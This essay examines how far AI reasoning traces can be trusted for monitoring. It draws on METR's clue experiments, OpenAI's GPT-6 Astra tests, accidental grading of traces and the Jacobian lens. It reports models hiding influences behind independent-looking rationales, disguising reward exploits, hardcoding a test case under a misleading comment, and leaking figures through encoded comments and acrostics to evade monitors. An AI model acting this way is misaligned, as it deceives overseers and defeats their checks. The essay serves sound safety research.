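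METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because with ordinary prompts Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. To check this, METR worked with the company Gray Swan, whose expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing. METR reports that its findings held up under modest pressure of this kind.

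The experiment gives good support for using the trace to monitor behaviour that a model can't carry out without writing, but much less for using it to find a bias or preference that needs no working, such as deference to the professor. Which behaviours require writing also changes, because a stronger model may be able to do in one pass what an older model had to write out.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

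OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Its earlier study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model.

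OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In the hint experiments, OpenAI changed the prompt and the monitor had to decide whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In other tests, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took or look for signs of cheating on a programming task.

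The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score therefore avoids the problem of counting mentions only where a hint had an effect.

When the monitor could read only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter traces, which often lacked the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when comparing longer traces of similar length.

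It remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one that added a patient's opinion to health questions. In both, the added information shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave what OpenAI describes as "an independent-looking rationale". This is the same failure as in the metadata example, measured in a 2026 model. Yet on the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. The trace can evidently leave out an influence that the answer mentions, so a reader should check both.

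In the programming test, Astra often described workarounds that exploited the reward as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more explicitly described them as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment, but a person reading the trace can easily miss an exploit that is described so blandly.

Astra was also much better at following instructions about the form of its trace. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, Astra filled its trace with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug. It still answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need written reasoning to recall the name.

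OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. This fits METR's argument, and Astra is a much stronger model than those METR tested. But Astra could sometimes evade monitors on sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to. The trace also offers little protection on tasks where Astra didn't need to reason in writing.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the shorter traces and the independent-looking rationales appeared without that instruction. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

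### When graders read the trace

Rewarding a model for how its trace looks can make the trace less informative, because the model can learn to stop mentioning behavior that lowers its score while continuing to engage in it.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally used this kind of grading in some of its training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it would expect a loss under enough pressure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders were language models that read and scored transcripts, and that these scores fed into the reward. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

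OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September, recommend keeping traces away from automated graders. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that this is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitoring. The guidelines appeared 26 days after Astra's release and describe general good practice, so they don't establish whether Astra's graders were given its traces.

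Hiding the trace from graders may not completely protect it from the effects of training. The same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to phrase its answers in a certain way could also change how it writes its traces. Pressure to use fewer tokens could also remove evidence from the trace, even if no grader reads it.

### Three readings of a comment

A comment in a program could be a note that the model uses, documentation imitated from programmers, or a justification for a reader. The following function, made up for illustration, could fit any of these:

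```python
def shipping_cost(weight):
    # heavy parcels have a flat rate
    if weight == 37:
        return 12
    return 2 * weight
```

Suppose the prompt includes a test that expects a shipping cost of 12 for a parcel weight of 37. The model's code passes by treating that one weight as a special case, but the comment describes a general rule about heavy parcels. The model may have written the comment as a plan and then failed to carry it out. It may have written a comment typical of the shipping code in its training data. Or it may have given an acceptable reason for a line that a reviewer would otherwise question.

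Changing the test is a good first step. If the expected cost of 12 is now for a weight of 41, and the model writes `weight == 41` under the same comment, the test determined the line. The comment is unfaithful whichever reading is correct, and telling the readings apart takes further evidence.

| Reading | Where such comments should appear | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A note the model uses | Above the code they concern, and more often on tasks the model finds hard | Blocking or falsifying the comments lowers the pass rate |
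| Documentation imitated from programmers | On easy lines as well as hard ones, in the style of the surrounding code | The base model comments in the same places, and blocking comments makes no difference |
| Justification for a reader | Around questionable code | The comments on questionable lines change with the expected reader, while the code stays the same |

To test the third reading, researchers could tell the model in some runs that a person will review its code, and in others that software will strip the comments before anyone sees them. Ordinary documentation should also become more common when a person will read the code, so researchers would need to compare questionable lines, such as special cases, with ordinary ones. An equal increase in comments on both would support documentation, while an increase mainly in reassuring comments on the questionable lines would support justification.

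More than one of these readings can be true at once. A comment that imitates human habits can still guide the next line, and a note that the model uses can also mislead a reviewer.

Under a pure outcome reward, no grader reads the comments, so the model is not directly rewarded for justifying itself. The model could still learn to do this from pretraining, since programmers often write comments to defend odd code to their colleagues. It could also learn this from a later stage of training in which people or other models rate the whole response.

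Comments can also hold material unrelated to the code around them. In one of OpenAI's tests, both Astra and Sol leaked confidential financial figures as part of a hidden side task. Astra usually put the figures in encoded comments in a web page, while Sol used less conspicuous methods, such as acrostics and image captions. OpenAI notes that Astra was easier to catch here because it hid the figures badly, though it had no less intent to hide them.

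### The "uh-oh moment"

Traces are hardest to interpret when they seem to reveal a motive. Zhao and colleagues report that the version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner trained from Llama3.1-8B "occasionally produces concerning chains of thought". They call this the "uh-oh moment", give one example, and cite it as a reason for more work on safety in training.

The report supports the limited conclusion that a model trained on problems it set for itself, with a reward based on running code, can write alarming text that nobody asked for. The reward ignores the reasoning and did not reliably prevent such text, so developers who use this kind of training should read the traces as well as the accuracy scores.

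A model may not have the motive that its text expresses. Suppose that, while setting a problem, a model writes that it wants to outwit whoever has to solve it. This system gives a higher reward for problems that the model usually, but not always, fails to solve, so the sentence could be a dramatic description of the task. It could also imitate the way people introduce puzzles, or the way villains talk in fiction. Or it could express an aim that would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. A single trace isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

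The example also doesn't show that the reward produced the text. To test this, researchers would have to give the original Llama model the same prompts and compare how often each version writes something similar. "Occasionally" doesn't specify a rate, and one striking example is as hard to generalise from as o3's strange repeated words.

A claim about motive needs evidence from behaviour. Researchers could resample the trace from just before an alarming sentence and check whether the programs that follow it differ from those that follow an ordinary sentence. They could then look for the same aim in unrelated tasks that are worded differently and where the model has nothing to gain from it. If the sentence changes neither the program nor anything else the model does, it probably doesn't reflect a motive. If the model repeatedly acts on the same aim in different settings, it is more reasonable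 to call that aim a motive, at least as a summary of what the model tends to do.

The absence of harm wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model had few opportunities to do damage. Zhao and colleagues' system rejected programs that used certain sensitive packages, such as those that give access to the operating system.

### Representations that a model can put into words

Researchers can also check a trace by comparing it with the model's internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

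At each layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the model holds a list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. A small change to these numbers alters the final layer's numbers at the same position and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

They then apply the average effect to a particular internal state and convert the result into scores for words:

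$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final numbers into token scores. The words with the highest scores are those that this state would tend to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging matters because a state might lead to a word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

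In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were not in the prompt either. In another, the lens showed that the model had registered a bug in code it was reading.

These representations do more than prepare words for output. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the output didn't make such deliberation explicit. It also sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could lead to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

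The same team trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that what a model would report if asked and its silent reasoning share some of the same representations. If so, a model could in principle report part of its reasoning faithfully, but it might still leave that part out, as Astra did with the patients' opinions.

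A complete report looks much less likely. The researchers describe the representations that the model can report as a small set within a much larger volume of processing that it can't. This supports the objection to demanding a full account from a trace, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a consideration that decided the answer and that the model could have reported.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers regard it as an incomplete picture. Its output also needs interpretation, since a word such as "trick" could refer to the model's own plan or to a suspicion about the prompt. If the lens found "test" or "cheat" at the shipping function's special case while the comment described a flat rate, that would be a reason to doubt the comment. A stronger test would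 be to remove the representation and see whether the special case disappears.

### Evidence for different uses

A trace can be useful without being faithful. If a comment helps a programmer find a bug, the programmer can confirm the bug by running the code, whatever led the model to write the comment. But someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan can't check the trace this way, so they need it to be faithful. The table lists common uses, roughly ordered from least to most demanding of the trace.

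| Use of the trace | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a program | The text points to a real fault | Run the code and confirm the fault |
| Checking a proof or calculation | The written steps are valid | Verify each step independently |
| Learning a method from it | The method works and the description is accurate | Apply the method to new problems |
| Finding the step that led to a wrong answer | The result depends on that step | Alter or resample the step and compare the results |
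| Monitoring for misconduct | The text differs when misconduct occurs | Measure missed cases and false alarms on the same model, including tasks it can do without writing, and repeat after further training |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected | The trace includes the factors that decided the result | Vary each factor separately, then compare its effect on the decision with what the trace reports |
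| Judging intent | The stated aim guides behaviour beyond this one response | Look for the same aim across settings, test whether removing it changes what the model does, and compare the trace with internal representations |
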